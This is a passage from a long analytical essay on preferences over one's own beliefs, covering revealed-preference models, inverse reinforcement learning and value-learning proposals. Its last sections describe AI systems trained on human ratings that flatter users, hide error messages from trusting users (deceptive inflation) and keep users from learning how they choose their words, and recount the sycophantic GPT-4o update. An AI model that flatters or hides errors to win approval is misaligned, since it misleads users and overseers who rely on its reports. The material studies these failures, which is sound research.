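In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, a person assigns a utility to each credence they might end up with, updates by Bayes's rule and chooses sources of news by expected utility. Eliaz and Spiegler show that adding external results and later decisions to the outcomes doesn't change which sources the person chooses. The model therefore covers many kinds of anticipatory feeling, and it isn't empty if it still rules out some patterns of choice.

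One pattern it forbids looks natural. A patient who is 90 per cent sure of being healthy wants a conclusive test and prefers it to every less informative one. The same patient would rather not take the test if only 10 per cent sure of being healthy.

A weaker test shows why no function of the patient's credence can produce both preferences. It never clears anyone who is ill, and it clears 80 out of 81 healthy people. Everyone else gets the result "unclear". A patient whose credence in being healthy starts at 0.9 will be cleared with probability 0.9 × 80/81 = 8/9. The remaining 1/9 consists of 0.1 for being ill and about 0.011 for being healthy but not cleared, so an unclear result lowers the patient's credence to 0.1.

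Taking the full test is equivalent to taking the weaker test and then, if the result is unclear, a second test that gives a definite answer. An unclear result leaves the patient at 0.1, and a patient at 0.1 would refuse the second test. So a patient at 0.9 should prefer the weaker test alone. If remaining at 0.1 is worth 0.9 points more than knowing, the weaker test is worth 0.1 points more than the full one, because the patient gets the unclear result one time in nine.

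The prohibition covers fewer cases than it may seem to. The applicant who was both hopeful and nervous wanted news when their chances were good and avoided it when their chances were one in a hundred. At a credence of 0.9, hearing the result is worth 0.900 to this applicant and waiting is worth 0.589, but a source that would either confirm the job or lower their credence to 0.01 is worth 0.905. The model allows this preference because the applicant prefers a little remaining hope to a definite no. To test the model, a doctor could therefore offer the weaker test to patients who say they want the full one.

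The model also rules out some preferences among newspapers. Suppose that whenever a reader thinks the left is more likely than not to be right about some question, she prefers a paper with a slight left-wing bias to an objective one, and an objective paper to one with a slight right-wing bias. If the left-wing paper reports in the left's favour, she becomes confident but not certain, because she allows for the bias. Her choice of that paper shows that she prefers this state to knowing the truth. But if she starts out almost certain that the left is right, a report against the left in the right-wing paper will also leave her confident but not certain. The model then implies that she prefers the right-wing paper to the objective one, which contradicts the preference we assumed.

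Eliaz and Spiegler consider three ways to allow such choices. The first is to replace expected utility with another rule, but they doubt that anyone could justify a particular replacement. The second is to include the prior as well as the posterior in the utility function. However, today's prior is yesterday's posterior, so it is unclear how far back the description should go. Also, no choice could show whether the person would rather have reached a credence of 0.5 from 0.2 or from 0.8. The third, which they favour, is to give up Bayesian updating.

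The claim still has some content when the outcomes include the prior. Even the most permissive version of Dillenberger and Raymond's model keeps independence when the overall odds are fixed, so a sick person who prefers medical test A to test B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C. Another condition links choices at different odds. If an applicant prefers applying to firm X over firm Y when both firms reply early, and also when both reply late, they must still prefer X when a coin toss decides whether the reply will come early or late.

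Nielsen's results may count against these models, in which a person's taste for early or late news can't depend on how the question is worded. Adding the wording to the outcome would repeat Armstrong's trick. The claim that people have a utility function over credences is informative only if the modeller is willing to stop adding details and accept such a result as a refutation.

### Recovering beliefs, tastes and updating from choices

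A model can rule out some choices and still leave us unable to tell what a person likes to believe. The hopeful applicant's feeling is worth √q, where q is again the credence in getting the job. Another applicant's might be worth √q − 3q. If sure of getting the job, the first has 1 point and the second has −2. Being sure of rejection is worth 0 to both, so the second would much rather be sure of rejection. Yet at a credence of 0.5, both would give up as much as 0.21 points to keep the letter sealed. They would also make the same choice between any other sources of news, because the extra term, −3q, has the same average whichever source they choose.

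Eliaz and Spiegler prove this for any number of possible results. A choice between sources reveals only how a person ranks spreads of posteriors that average to their prior. To find out whether someone would rather be sure of good news or of bad news, we would have to let them choose between the two, and an honest source can't offer that choice to a person with a credence of 0.5.

Salonia shows that departures from Bayesian updating can solve this problem, because distorted posteriors need not average to the prior. Salonia looks at how people choose between sets of future options when the options they get also carry information. For example, an investor may be deciding whether to open a banking app. Opening it will show how the market is doing and let the investor trade, but the investor may foresee that good news will make them too optimistic.

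Suppose that after using the app, the investor will have an accurate credence of 0.5 that the market is in a good state, but they would like to be certain that it is. Buying shares gains 10 points in a good market and loses 12 in a bad one, and keeping cash is worth 0. The expected utility of buying is therefore −1 under the accurate credence and 10 under the pleasant one. For each option, the investor in the model multiplies the expected utility under the pleasant credence by a weight that represents the strength of the temptation, then adds the expected utility under the accurate credence. They choose the option with the higher total. They also lose utility if they resist the option that has the higher expected utility under the pleasant credence.

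| Weight on the pleasant belief | Score for buying | Score for cash | What the investor does | Most they would pay an adviser who is bound to keep cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | Keeps cash | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | 0 | Keeps cash with an effort | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | Buys | 1 |

The investor in the middle row acts like the one above, but would pay for an adviser to avoid the strain of resisting temptation. Paying to restrict one's future choices is therefore evidence of the temptation, even in people who never give in. Salonia proves that if a person's choices satisfy eight axioms, a full record of those choices determines their prior, their tastes for outcomes and beliefs, the evidence they would most like to see, and the weight wherever it affects their choices. The tastes are unique except for the choice of scale and zero point.

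One axiom connects the temptation to the wish for a belief by requiring that a person feel no temptation when the same option is best on both the accurate evidence and the evidence they would prefer. Without this axiom, paying for an adviser could be a sign of ordinary impatience or poor reasoning about probabilities.

The method works only for people who foresee their own wishful thinking. The participants who misread striped patterns when a pattern meant a possible shock might not have known they were doing so, and would then have had no reason to pay for protection against it. An investor might also hire an adviser out of laziness, so an experimenter would need to check the other axioms before drawing conclusions from the fee. But someone who preferred cash when free to choose and still paid for the adviser, in a way that broke the axioms, would refute the model, whereas no choices could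 refute the left-foot function.

### The goal an agent pursues most intelligently

Kosoy answered the left-foot example differently. She defined an agent's utility function as the one it pursues most intelligently, measuring intelligence by the agent's chance of outscoring a randomly chosen agent. She pointed out that the function applies to possible universes, not to choices, and claimed there is no trivial way to construct one that makes a given agent look close to maximally intelligent.

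But universes include what people do in them, so a utility function can be worth 1 if Armstrong's subject always acts exactly as he is disposed to act, and 0 otherwise. The subject scores 1 in every situation, and an agent picked at random to replace him will almost always score 0. By Kosoy's measure, he therefore pursues this function with almost perfect intelligence.

Kosoy had acknowledged that her definition might need to give more weight to simple functions, and this example suggests that the result would depend mostly on how heavily complexity is penalized. Suppose an observer records 1,000 of the applicant's choices and gives each candidate function 1 point for every choice it explains, minus a penalty for every bit needed to write it down. This score is cruder than Kosoy's measure, but it shows the trade-off between explaining more choices and keeping the function simple.

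| Function | Choices explained | Length in bits | Score with a penalty of 1 per bit | Score with a penalty of 10 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 700 | 50 | 650 | 200 |
| Salary and nervousness | 900 | 80 | 820 | 100 |
| A separate clause for each choice | 1,000 | 10,000 | −9,000 | −99,000 |

The function with a separate clause for each choice, which is Armstrong's trick, loses badly at both penalties. The function that includes nervousness wins with a penalty of 1 and loses with a penalty of 10, so whether the applicant has a preference about their own beliefs depends on the penalty. With more data (10,000 choices at the same success rates), that function would win at both penalties.

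The length of a function also depends on the language it is written in. "Nervous" is one word in English, but a description of nervousness in terms of particles would be very long, perhaps longer than a description of a moving left foot. Kosoy's definition therefore needs the high-level terms that she defended against Demski. Someone has to choose those terms before the calculation starts, and the choice already reflects a view of what people are likely to care about.

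Demski has also used simplicity to answer the charge that the claim is empty. In another exchange on the forum, he accepted that utility theory doesn't strictly exclude any behaviour. He argued, though, that assuming people have simple goals and beliefs leads to different predictions from assuming they follow simple rules, especially about what they will do in unfamiliar situations when they have time to think. He was unsure what argument would show that capable agents have simple goals, and thought that rules describe some behaviour better. Stepping off with the left foot is probably one example, since it is easier to describe as a habit than as something the subject is trying to achieve.

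Kosoy's comparison with random agents also causes a problem specific to feelings and beliefs. One function might subtract a point for each week of feeling anxious, while another adds a point for each week of feeling calm. For a person who is always either anxious or calm, the two differ only by a constant, so they predict the same choices. But an agent picked at random may be a program with no feelings. It would score zero under both functions, so the person would look less intelligent than the program under the first and more intelligent under the second. Kosoy could compare the person only with agents that have human feelings, but the definition would then apply only to such agents, and she had claimed that it applies to all agents.

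## Learning preferences over beliefs from choices and statements

Kosoy wanted a machine that could study a person and work out their utility function. Computer scientists already do a limited version of this, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a number to each action in each state of the world, and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The sum of a person's rewards over time serves as their utility.

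Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists independently developed nearly the same mathematics as researchers in inverse reinforcement learning. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a reward function for what travellers want from a route, such as speed, safety or scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. That function describes roads and journeys. To learn that someone would rather not know a test result, a program needs a reward function that also describes what the person believes.

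### A planner and a reward

Armstrong later worked on this problem himself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is the planner, meaning whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill at getting what they want, along with all of their biases. If π stands for what the person would do in every situation, then

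p(R) = π.

An observer sees π and wants to find R. The usual approach is to assume a planner and solve for the reward. Most often, the observer assumes that the person is noisily rational and chooses each option with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected reward),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose a driver takes a scenic road instead of the motorway on eight days out of ten. The odds are 4 to 1, so if β is 1, the scenic road must be worth about 1.4 points more (the natural logarithm of 4). If β is 0.5, the same driving implies a difference of 2.8 points. If the driver wrongly believes that the motorway is closed, their choice of road is little evidence of which one they prefer. The observer's conclusion about R therefore depends on what they assume about p, including the driver's beliefs.

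### Rewards for knowing and not knowing

In most of these models, the reward depends only on the external state and the action. When a person can't see the state directly and must rely on credences, computer scientists call the situation a partially observable Markov decision process. The expected reward of an act is then linear in the credences (*Optimal Sensing via Multi-armed Bandit Relaxations in Mixed Observability Domains*, 2016), as it was for the walker with the umbrella.

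Good's theorem therefore applies, and a rational planner with this kind of reward never gives up reward to avoid free information or to get information it can't use. If a person does either, the observer has to explain it as irrational planning or invent an external reward, such as a dislike of clinics.

Roboticists had their own reason to let rewards depend on beliefs, because they wanted robots that would go and find things out. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (2016) defines the reward as a function of the credences and the action, which includes the ordinary kind of reward as a special case. A simple version appears in *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning* (2022):

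reward = w₁ × expected external reward + w₂ × uncertainty.

Uncertainty here is the entropy of the credences. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 bit at a credence of 0.5 and 0 when the person is sure. A negative w₂ describes a robot that should gather information, or a nervous job applicant. A positive w₂ describes someone who would rather not know. Describing the hopeful applicant requires a different formula, because entropy is 0 whether the person is sure of good news or sure of bad news.

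*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) notes that when rewards depend on beliefs, the best policy can be one that no ordinary partially observable problem would produce. An example is paying to keep a result sealed.

It also gives the observer more ways to be wrong. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts an agent that values information only for its use, which requires planning far ahead, with one that values information directly, one step at a time, as an easier substitute for planning. Someone who asks for every piece of news might likewise want to know things for their own sake, a preference that belongs in R, or might just follow a rule of thumb, which belongs in p, because news is usually useful.

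### A declined test

Suppose a woman's parent has an inherited disease, so her credence that she carries the gene is 0.5. A clinic offers her a free test, but she doesn't go. She may think the test is useless, be putting it off, or prefer not to know. Each explanation is a different (p, R) pair. In the table, the trip to the clinic is worth −6 points to her, and any practical benefit of the result comes a week later.

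| Explanation | Planner p | Reward R |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks it useless | Picks the best act | Trip −6, result 0 |
| Putting it off | Divides a reward d weeks away by 1 + d | Trip −6, result +10 |
| Prefers not to know | Picks the best act | Trip −6, result +10, and +12 for each bit of uncertainty |

If she thinks the test is useless, going is worth −6. If she prefers not to know, going is worth −6 + 10 − 12 = −8. If she is putting it off, going this week seems to be worth −6 + 10/2 = −1, while going next week seems to be worth −6/2 + 10/3 = 0.33. So she plans to go next week, and when next week comes, she makes the same plan again.

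All three pairs predict that she stays at home, so her absence gives the observer no reason to favour any of them. The same explanations could account for low take-up of a real test, such as the one for Huntington's disease. To tell the pairs apart, the observer needs to see what she does when something changes.

| | A new treatment makes the result worth 7 points more | A nurse can take the sample at a visit she is making anyway | The clinic has a sample and will tell her the result unless she returns a form |
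|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it useless | Goes | Doesn't mind | Ignores the form |
| Putting it off | Still plans to go next week | Accepts | Ignores the form |
| Prefers not to know | Stays at home | Refuses | Returns the form |

In the last column, we assume that returning the form takes 1 point of effort. If she prefers not to know, hearing the result is worth 10 − 12 = −2, so the form is worth sending. Sending it is the most revealing of the three observations, because she has to act to stay ignorant. A rational planner who cared only about external outcomes would not make that effort, unless she feared how an insurer might react.

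If she does nothing, the observer learns much less, because a woman who prefers not to know may also put off returning forms. The observer can use the treatment to learn how strong her wish is, as well as whether she has it. With these numbers, she would go to the clinic for a treatment worth more than 8 extra points.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

The observer can keep several explanations open at first. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that assigns probabilities to many combinations of utilities, beliefs, noise and impatience, and updates them by Bayes's rule. For the woman, such a program might start with a probability of 1/3 for each pair. If she hears about the treatment and still doesn't go, the probability that she finds the test useless falls to 0, and the other two rise to 1/2 each.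 If she then refuses the nurse's offer, only the wish not to know remains. With noisy planners, the same evidence would shift the probabilities more gradually.

Evans and colleagues tested their program on people walking to lunch on a small map. In one case, someone takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. They may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or they may have wanted the café all along and taken the long way to avoid passing a tempting doughnut shop. When 40 people wrote their own explanations of this route, the three most common kinds were also the program's top three.

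In another experiment, the same person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program still gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because the choices fitted someone who gives in to temptation when it is close. Of the 50 people who judged the same three trips, 54 per cent agreed. A program that did not model temptation would have inferred a preference for doughnuts.

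This was an early demonstration that a program can infer false beliefs and preferences together. But the program's utilities depended only on places and actions, so it could represent a walker who was wrong about the noodle shop but not one who preferred to stay wrong. It would have to attribute the woman's absence from the clinic to impatience, noise or a mistake, such as thinking that the test costs money. It couldn't infer that she prefers not to know, because Bayes's rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that wasn't included.

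### Every reward fits some planner

Two years later, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that if the observer puts every planner and every reward function on the list, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour the observer saw.

They also described three pairs that fit any behaviour but give no useful account of what the person wants:

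- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply contains their behaviour.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the act with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the act with the lowest immediate reward.

When too many explanations fit the data, machine learning researchers usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help here, measuring a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any correct pair has to reproduce all of the person's behaviour, including mistakes, so its description can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three pairs above need little more than that description, so they are among the simplest.

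Armstrong's left-foot function scored much worse than its rivals when the score penalized every bit of the utility function but let the rivals leave some choices unexplained. Here, each pair must explain every choice. A pair in which the woman values her health but puts things off has to specify how much she puts off and when, and those details make the planner longer.

Favouring simple explanations can't even distinguish a person's preferences from their opposite. If (p, R) fits, so does the pair in which R has its signs reversed and the planner reliably picks the worst act instead of the best. Describing the reversal takes only a few extra bits. Under the reversed pair, the woman who returns the form longs to know the result but reliably picks the act that serves her preferences worst. This pair predicts the same behaviour as the original in every column of the table, so no further offer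 from the clinic could rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the useless pairs are about as simple as any, provided the programming language is reasonable. They conjectured, but did not prove, that a sensible pair is more complex. They reasoned that it has to record the exact size of each bias, such as how much more irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine.

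They concluded that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake, and can't get these from observation alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. A relevant example is the assumption that someone who goes to some trouble to avoid a piece of news probably doesn't want it.

Looking inside the person might also help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he looks so confident. Her reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites, but her beliefs about who will win also differ, so both explanations fit the same call. If Alice were a program, we could check its code to see whether it estimated her chances from the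 cards or from Bob's manner, but with a human brain we would first have to find out which activity represents the cards.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. This allows for forgetfulness and bad habits, and it makes the reversed planner unlikely, since finding the worst act every time would take as much thought as finding the best. But the assumption is itself normative, so it supports Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion more than it refutes it.

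### What recent work adds

Even an observer who knows the planner can't recover the reward function completely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this limit, which economists and computer scientists had both already derived. Suppose each state is given an arbitrary number, which is added to the person's reward when they arrive and subtracted afterwards, adjusting for how they discount the future. Their choices stay the same, so behaviour can't reveal these numbers.

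This limit applies to preferences over beliefs if the state includes what a person knows. Suppose the woman gives each week 0.9 times the weight of the week before. She might expect to lose 9 points from the shock of hearing the result, and feel no distress after that. Or she might expect no shock but lose 1 point in every following week, which also adds up to 9 points after weighting. She would make the same choices in both cases, so the observer couldn't tell from them whether she dreads hearing the news or living with it.

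Choices can separate the shock of learning the result from the distress of living with it only if the knowledge may stop mattering. For example, if a complete cure were due in four weeks, the shock would still subtract 9 points, but living with the result until then would subtract only about 3.

Assuming the wrong planner is more dangerous, because the observer gets no sign of the mistake. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a noisily rational planner can account for any behaviour in which the person has some chance of taking each option. The method then returns a definite reward function that may not be the person's own. If the woman is putting off the test, the inferred reward function might include a dislike of clinics that she doesn't have.

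*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) is more cautious. It assumes a Bayesian agent for whom getting information has a cost, and returns a set of utility functions and costs that fit the agent's choices. The woman's absence would fit either a useless result with a small cost or a useful result with a large one. In the model, however, the cost comes from getting the information, not from having it.

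Sometimes the observer can act without choosing among the explanations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI system might take, given all the beliefs about the world that are consistent with its past behaviour. The same approach would work for the woman. If every remaining pair implies that she will ignore a leaflet, the clinic can stop printing leaflets without knowing why she would ignore them.

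*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer rewards, and proposes using tasks with known rewards to learn how rewards show up in behaviour. That is hard to do for preferences over beliefs. An experimenter can decide that a prize is worth $10, but can't decide how much a participant minds knowing whether they won it, and would have to ask them.

### Asking as well as watching

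Questions can reveal preferences that choices can't, because people can compare lives that no honest source of news could offer them. For example, one could ask the woman whether she would rather spend years believing that she was a carrier but stay healthy until 80, or spend years believing that she wasn't but fall ill at 70.

A program can learn from such answers by assuming that the chance of preferring one history to another depends on the difference in their rewards, much as the driver's choice of road did. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) applies this method to histories described in terms of credences. It shows that errors in estimating those credences add to the usual error in the learned reward from having too few answers. More answers reduce the sampling error but don't correct the estimates of the credences. If the program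 estimates the woman's credence that she is a carrier at 50 per cent when she is privately almost sure of it, it will misjudge what she would lose by finding out.

People also judge what they believe happened, which may not be what did happen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a condition under which an observer who knows how a person forms such beliefs can recover the person's values from their feedback. The model of the person's beliefs must be complete, meaning that any two reward functions that would produce the same feedback also assign the same value to what actually happened. A patient who believes there was no result may give full marks to an assistant that hid one from her. If she would give the same marks whether the assistant hid nothing or hid the result well, her marks can't show which she prefers.

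Both methods assume that the person has an answer to give. The woman may say that she wants to be honest with herself and, a minute later, that she doesn't want to hear the result. The religious believer similarly wanted the truth but not doubt. Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, calls values contradictory when firm opinions conflict, and underdefined when someone has no strong opinion and their answer depends on the wording. He also says that a clever person or machine can manipulate people's values.

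### Building a utility function from the pieces

Armstrong responded by proposing to construct a utility function instead of looking for a hidden one. His plan starts by collecting partial preferences, the small comparisons people make in their heads, such as that one outcome would be better than another or that some past act was a mistake. A comparison counts only if the person makes it in a reasonable situation, or would make it in a hypothetical one close to real life. This excludes judgements produced by drugs or brain surgery.

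The plan also collects meta-preferences, which are preferences about preferences, such as the woman's wish to be less afraid of the test. Meta-preferences can strengthen or weaken the preferences they are about, and can change the rules for combining them. The plan combines preferences into a single utility function over whole histories of the world, giving stronger preferences more weight.

Armstrong proposed treating preferences over beliefs as preferences about what kind of person to be, but was unsure whether one should simply add these up. Suppose the woman wants to be someone who faces facts and also lives without dread. She could have the test and hear the result now, or have it and wait to hear the result until a treatment exists.

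| | Faces facts | Lives without dread | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears now | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Hears once a treatment exists | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

Adding the two scores favours hearing now, while taking the lower one favours waiting, because it protects both parts of how she sees herself. Armstrong suggested a smoothed version of the minimum for preferences of this kind, and ordinary addition for preferences about the outside world. He acknowledged that his choices were somewhat arbitrary, and he wanted an adequate utility function, not an optimal one.

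A theorem by London and Mohseni gives some support to working out one's values before acting on them. Suppose the woman values taking the test at −2 and declining it at 0. She then realises that "taking the test" covers both of the options in the table, and decides that hearing now is worth −8 and hearing once a treatment exists is worth 4. If she considers the two equally likely, their average is still −2, but she can now choose the one worth 4 instead of declining. London and Mohseni prove that under broad conditions such reflection has a positive expected value. A person who finds it distressing to think about the disease would have to subtract that distress from the expected value.

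*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* expresses sympathy for the plan but doubts about its details. Humans would have to design many parts of Armstrong's scheme by hand, and in fields such as image recognition, large models with lots of computing power have outperformed hand-designed parts. The post also argues that people often describe how to reason about their values in ways that would be disastrous if a machine followed them. Wei Dai similarly objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to the ordinary preferences, though someone then has to decide which cases those are.

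### Giving up the utility function as the target

Armstrong wanted a utility function mainly because it is stable. He thought events tend to push agents who don't maximise expected utility into doing so, and that it is better to start with a decent function than to drift into an unknown one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that this pressure is so strong. They cite arguments by Thornley and Petersen that an agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid money pumps, as long as it never accepts an offer it likes less than one it has already turned down.

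This matters for the woman because she may have no overall preference between knowing and not knowing. If she were indifferent, a payment of £10 would be enough to get her to take the test. But if she can't weigh peace of mind against honesty with herself, £10 may make no difference. A utility function has to rank one option higher or make them exactly equal, and either would attribute to her an opinion she doesn't have. Armstrong would presumably reply that the machine has to do something, and that a constructed preference is better than an accidental one.

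Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a utility function leaves out people's reasons. Two women may each lose 12 points of utility by knowing their prognosis, one because she fears despair and the other because she thinks nobody should live by a prognosis. A new antidepressant might change the first woman's mind but not the second's, and we can't predict this difference from the number 12. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in stages, where a person first judges the options by several values, then weighs those values against each other where possible, and finally chooses.

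They consider aiming at what people would want if they were better informed, but call this only a partial solution, since people's values can change for reasons other than learning. It also works poorly for preferences over beliefs, because a fully informed version of the woman would already know whether she carries the gene. She could no longer choose not to know, so her wishes are a poor guide to whether the real woman should hear the result.

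They propose that an AI system should follow the norms of its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on these norms. A norm might require an assistant to ask before revealing a medical result, which would protect the woman's wish without measuring it. But the assistant would still have to interpret her answer. If she says "not now", she may want to know later or may never want to know. The norm limits the problem of inferring p and R to a single question but doesn't remove it.

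The two sides disagree less than they appear to on a question this narrow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for limited tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. A reward function for one test, with a term for what the woman knows, could qualify if she is willing to make that trade. But they reject combining such functions into one that covers her whole life, which Armstrong's plan requires.

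## What a system serving these preferences would do to people's beliefs

As Armstrong observed about spoilers, a system that maximises people's enjoyment has to control what they know. For the viewer of a murder mystery, this harmlessly means not revealing the killer until the end. Such control is riskier when someone wants to hold a particular belief, because the easiest way to satisfy that preference is often to change the belief without changing the facts.

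### Flattery or lessons

Suppose the amateur singer has a solo next month. Let q be the chance that she will sing it well and p her credence that she will. She values singing well with weight w and believing that she will with weight 1 − w, so her expected utility is

wq + (1 − w)p.

Both q and p are now 0.3. An AI system can either flatter her, which raises her credence to 0.9 and changes nothing else, or teach her, which raises both q and p to 0.6.

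| | Chance of singing well | Her credence | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6(1 − w) |
| Lessons | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Lessons, then flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 − 0.3w |

If the system has time for either flattery or lessons but not both, it flatters her when w, the weight she puts on the facts, is below 0.5. With a w of 0.2, flattery gains 0.48 and lessons gain 0.30. If it has time for both, it does both unless she cares only about how well she actually sings.

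The singer may also want her beliefs to be accurate. Suppose her loss is the squared distance between credence and truth, as it was for the fan who wanted only to be right, multiplied by a constant a. Her expected loss is then 0.21a at the start, 0.57a after flattery, 0.24a after lessons and 0.33a after both. With w still at 0.2, the gains are as follows.

| Weight on accuracy, a | Flattery | Lessons | Lessons, then flattery |
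|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The system gives the singer lessons rather than only flattering her once a exceeds about 0.55. It still flatters her after the lessons, and starts to tone the compliments down only when a reaches about 2.7. When a is 3, the best credence for her to have after lessons is 0.73, although the evidence supports 0.6. A squared penalty is tiny for small exaggerations, as it was for the fan who enjoyed expecting a win.

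Yudkowsky's idea that joy in a discovery counts only if the discovery is real suggests a different function, wq + (1 − w)qp, in which her confidence has value only if she sings well. Under this function, lessons score higher than flattery at every w. But lessons followed by flattery still score highest, because extra confidence adds value when she sings well and subtracts nothing when she doesn't.

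All of this assumes that flattery raises the singer's credence. If she were a Bayesian who knew how the system chose its words, the averaging rule would apply and its compliments could not raise her credence on average. A credence of 0.9 means that she is wrong about the system or isn't updating properly. So a system that serves her wish to believe has a reason to keep her from learning how it chooses its words, as well as how good her voice is.

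### When ratings follow beliefs

Now take a singer whose w is 1, meaning she wants to sing well and places no value on believing that she does. The system is trained on her ratings, without access to w. She gives high ratings when she thinks her singing has improved. Flattery leaves her with a credence of 0.9 and lessons leave her with 0.6, so flattery gets higher ratings. The system therefore flatters her, even though flattery has no value under her utility function.

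Developers train most chatbots partly in this way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the chatbot produce answers that the program scores highly. Such a system gives both singers the same compliments. This is correct for the singer whose w is 0.2, because her utility function does favour flattery, but it is a mistake when w is 1, because the system is treating her credence as the thing she cares about. Playing each singer a recording of her own voice would show the difference. The singer who wants skill would take back her high ratings, while the one who wants the belief would resent the recording.

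Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave a formal account of training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened. Each possible history has a true value. The person sees some of it, forms a belief about the rest, and compares histories by their expected value under that belief. With enough comparisons, standard training recovers this apparent value and maximises it. On average,

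apparent value − true value = overestimate − underestimate,

where the overestimate counts only histories that the person rates too highly, and the underestimate only those they rate too low.

Suppose the behaviour with the highest apparent value differs from the one with the highest true value. The first looks better but is worse, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a system gains apparent value while increasing overestimation, and overjustification when it loses true value while reducing underestimation. They prove that at least one of these must occur if what the person sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise.

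For the singer who wants only to sing well, a good solo is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

| | Apparent value | True value | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Lessons | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Flattery is deceptive inflation. It also technically meets the definition of overjustification, because the singer now rarely doubts herself on the occasions when she would sing well. A more typical example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to plan the next step. In simulations, Lang and colleagues trained a software assistant that hid error messages when the user was too trusting and filled the log with unwanted detail when the user was too suspicious.

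They also tried telling the learning program what the simulated user believed. In three of four test cases, it then found the best behaviour where standard training had not. In the other case, it kept hiding errors because the user's comparisons fitted more than one set of values. Two value functions produce the same feedback if, whatever the user sees, they have the same average under the user's resulting beliefs. The 2025 paper *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* addresses this ambiguity, which disappears given a complete model of the person's beliefs.

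The theorem does not protect a singer who values only the belief. She can accurately report her credence, which is all she values, so the apparent and true values of flattery are the same.

### The chatbot update that OpenAI withdrew

AI researchers call it sycophancy when a system tells users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

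Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The Decoder adds that the chatbot's new memory feature strengthened the effect, and that OpenAI had no tests for excessive friendliness. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company went ahead because users in a trial had rated it well. Users' approval therefore affected both the training and the decision to release the update.

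OpenAI also wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. A choice of personalities would help if people differ only in how much praise they like. It would do little for a singer who wants to improve but mistakes compliments for accurate feedback, since she would probably pick the personality that praised her most.

The explanation comes from the company itself, and approval may not be the usual cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages in the training of three small open models. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. On three tests, their sycophancy scores after the imitation stage were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training.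 Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

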